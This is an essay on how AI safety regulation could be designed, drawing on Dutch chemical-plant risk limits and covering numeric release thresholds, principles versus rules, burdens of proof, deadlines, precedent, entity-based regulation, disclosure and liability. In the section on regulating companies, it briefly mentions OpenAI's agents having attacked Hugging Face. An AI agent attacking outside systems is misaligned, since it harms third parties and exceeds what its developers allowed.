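The Netherlands tried to decide whether chemical plants were safe by setting a limit of a one in a million chance a year that a person living nearby would be killed. But consultants using different software got significantly different results, so whether a plant passed could depend on who did the calculation. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how researchers elsewhere in Europe studied the same problem by having seven teams analyse a single ammonia store and comparing their results.

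The Dutch government responded by requiring everyone to use one program, SAFETI-NL, and one manual. This made the results more consistent, but somebody still had to choose the program's assumptions. Under the *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*, published by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, a government ministry formally adopts any change to the method.

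RIVM's *Consequence study SAFETI-NL 8* examined 149 situations to see how a new version of the program would change the zone in which building was restricted. The zone shrank in about two-thirds of them and grew in the rest. In two situations, the larger zone could contribute to a breach that a company or local authority would have to fix, although nothing at the plant had changed. The limit also left some decisions to judgement. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues explain that officials still had to justify changes in "societal risk", the risk of accidents that kill many people at once.

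A limit for AI would leave similar choices. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that has more than a 10% chance of giving a novice correct instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure. In tests, 2% of attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

Whoever decides how many times a novice would try also decides whether the developer may release the model. With five attempts the chance is 9.6%, which is low enough for release, but with six it is 11.4%, which is too high.

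The rule still helps, because the regulator chooses the number of attempts once, in public, before it knows whose model will fail. Developers can run the test themselves before they submit a model, and rivals face the same test. A court can easily check whether the testers made five attempts, though it could never decide whether a model was "safe enough". But the rule also gives every developer a reason to lobby over the number of attempts, and a mistake in that number affects every model.

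### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, supervise developers closely and add rules as practices become established. A principle might require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and might keep staff permanently in developers' offices. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as what information a developer must report. Others, such as those on training data, should stay general, because nobody fully understands how the data can make a model dangerous and a detailed rule could be useless or harmful. This broadly fits Kaplow's argument about costs.

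Regulators can also begin with concrete rules and move towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators did this, using rules written by their own experts. Most AI regulators lack the expertise to write rules so early.

The recommendation has gained some support since 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes it for Britain, while warning that strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. Fixing technical rules early has also proved risky. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major law in force or in draft relied on the belief that progress came mainly from ever larger initial training runs. Developers had since found other ways to improve their models.

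Financial regulation is a less encouraging precedent. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) cites the legal scholar Julia Black's account of how regulators retreated from principles after the financial crisis. A principle such as "keep risk acceptable" restrains a company only if someone with the knowledge and power to disagree checks what the company does. Close supervision is also the part of the proposal governments can most easily neglect, because passing a broad duty costs much less than hiring people to enforce it. The EU probably comes closest to the whole proposal, but it lets developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

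The proposal also leaves open who decides that a practice has settled. An agency may prefer to keep its discretion indefinitely. One solution would be to make it review its demands every year and either write down any it has made repeatedly or explain why they should remain a matter of judgement.

### Criteria, reasons and the burden of proof

Suppose two officials are considering the argument that a model gives no serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon. Outside specialists spent three weeks trying to extract dangerous instructions from the model and got little. One official would accept the argument, while the other would want six more weeks of testing.

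If the regulator had published how much outside testing it expected, the developer could have arranged that testing before submitting the case. Neither official could then have changed the requirement after seeing the results or learning which company was asking. The regulator could still keep the test questions secret. Officials would still need the power to ask for more testing when they found an unexpected weakness, but they should have to say what it was.

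Written reasons would also help, because the official who wants to accept the argument would have to answer the other official's objection that three weeks is too short. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that people record important decisions before acting on them. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided, and would state whether anyone could still undo the decision. The outcome would be added later. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. A government could keep the record's contents secret, but not its existence.

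If something later went wrong, reviewers would ask whether the decision had been reasonable at the time. This would protect an official who answered the objections properly but was unlucky. Otherwise, officials might refuse every difficult case, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away very sick patients.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure would be the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. They also warn that a record achieves little if it has no consequences, or if staff write down objections too late to affect the decision. A regulator could discourage late entries by requiring objectors to sign and date their objections before the decision-maker sees the final draft.

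A stated burden of proof would help if the officials agreed about the evidence but were judging it by different, unstated standards. Suppose both are 80% confident that the model is safe enough. If the law requires the developer to make them 95% confident, both should refuse. If it requires the regulator to show that the model is probably dangerous, both should accept.

This is an easy improvement, but it doesn't address differences in how confident officials are. The developer must also have a realistic way to meet the burden of proof. If the regulator cannot describe any evidence that would satisfy it, putting the burden on the developer amounts to a ban.

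### Deadlines and undecided cases

A deadline matters mostly because of what happens when the regulator misses it. Suppose a regulator misses the deadline for ten models in one year, and one of them is dangerous.

| If time runs out | The dangerous model | The nine safe models | Who pays for the indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default approval | Released | Released on time | The public |
| Default refusal | Held back | Held back until the regulator decides | Developers and their customers |

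Default refusal is better here if one dangerous release would do more harm than delaying nine safe ones. That seems clear if the danger is a pandemic, but less clear if it is a modest increase in fraud. Dangerous models may also be more common among undecided cases than among all cases, because officials probably take longest over models that worry them.

The defaults also change how developers and governments behave before the deadline. Under default approval, a developer gains by submitting an enormous file and answering questions slowly, though the regulator can prevent some of this by pausing the deadline while it waits for answers. A government could also weaken the regime without changing the law by cutting the regulator's staff until it missed most deadlines. The American AI Security Act would carry this risk because it generally lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its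 deadline.

Under default refusal, cutting the regulator's staff would block releases. An official could also stop a model by doing nothing, without having to give a reason the developer could challenge.

A regulator could avoid both defaults by sending the case, when time runs out, to a named senior official who must decide within a week and give reasons. Meanwhile, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This spreads the burden of delay more evenly, but it works only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. A strict deadline may still lead an official to accept a case they would have questioned further, so the official should be able to extend it if they state the problem.

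### Precedents

If a regulator accepted three weeks of outside testing for one model in January, a system of precedent would require it to accept three weeks for another model in April unless an official identified a relevant difference, such as the April model's ability to operate laboratory equipment. The developer could use evidence to dispute that claim, which it could not do if the official just felt that three weeks was too short.

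Davis went further and thought an agency could announce a single decision as a rule, because "a rule need not contain any generalization". Reiss could not see how this would make the decision less arbitrary. His doubt was reasonable, because if the January decision was a mistake, announcing it as a rule would let every later developer claim the same treatment. The regulator should therefore be able to abandon a bad precedent if it explains why.

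Precedents also become outdated quickly, because small differences between successive models add up. Developers can rely only on precedents they can read, but the details may include a competitor's secrets. The regulator could publish a short account of the kind and amount of evidence it accepted, and let each precedent expire after a year unless officials renewed it.

### Regulating companies in place of models

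Some critics think laws should centre on companies rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They particularly object to laws that identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used in training.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which performed better largely because it spent longer reasoning about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

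Training computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a large, regulated model helps invent a better design for a small one, someone has to decide whether the law covers the small one too. A developer with a model near the threshold would have reason to choose whichever answer kept the model below the threshold.

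*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that newer models soon surpass those at the frontier, so a fixed threshold keeps covering models that are no longer exceptional. A company's spending is easier to find in its accounts, though lawyers could still argue about what counts as AI research. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

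Regulating companies would let officials examine activities that a release review misses, such as how a developer protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. It would also cover training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an inspector who visited the company regularly might have asked how it isolated them, while an official who saw only finished models would have had no reason to ask.

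Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the proposal's requirements should be, so a regulated company might still need permission to release a model. Even if it did not, officials would have to judge whether the company's safety practices were good enough. They would make fewer but broader decisions and would work with the same few companies for years, which increases the risk of regulatory capture.

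### Disclosure and liability

A law that relies on disclosure, such as California's SB 53, doesn't require an official to decide whether a model is safe enough. It can still be useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of early regulation may be to help governments and the public understand the risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues also start with publication, because one company can do it without waiting for its rivals. They want companies to name who can stop a system, say when that arrangement began, and publish a number that outsiders can measure. They also want each company to show that it has used or tested its power to stop the system, or admit that it has not.

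An outsider could check such a statement much more easily than a general promise to be responsible. But if the statement shows that nobody can stop a dangerous system, disclosure alone does not make the company change. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and expect contracts and laws to follow.

Liability leaves the decision to a court after somebody has suffered harm. SB 1047 would have combined safety plans with a duty to take reasonable care, and let the state's attorney general seek damages. A court knows what went wrong and needs to examine only the models that caused harm. But it still has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, which is much the same judgement an approving official would have made, and it has to avoid being misled by hindsight.

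Liability works less well as the possible harm grows beyond what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500bn of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100bn. The expected damage is $500m, but the developer expects to pay only $100m. If a $200m safeguard would remove the risk, a developer that counts only its own losses will not buy it, although society would gain $300m. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay.

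### Evidence before a release

The case for deciding before release is strongest when the harm is irreversible, such as death, because damages paid afterwards cannot repair it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it before it takes effect. This supports requiring approval before a developer publishes a powerful model's files, but the argument is weaker for a service that the developer can switch off. The case for prior approval also assumes that the official has reliable evidence.

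The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes two changes to the American system for this reason. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the secret benchmark and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake and that no established criteria exist for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

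Her first proposal is to use federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and relevant staff. They do not depend on AI developers for money, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Her second proposal is for the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the security agencies.

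Outside assessors could well find errors that the NSA had missed, and published criteria would make it harder to choose partners as a favour. But the assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres. Liu expects the extra step to take some time and money, though she considers both manageable. The executive order has no test for whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, and neither proposal would add one.
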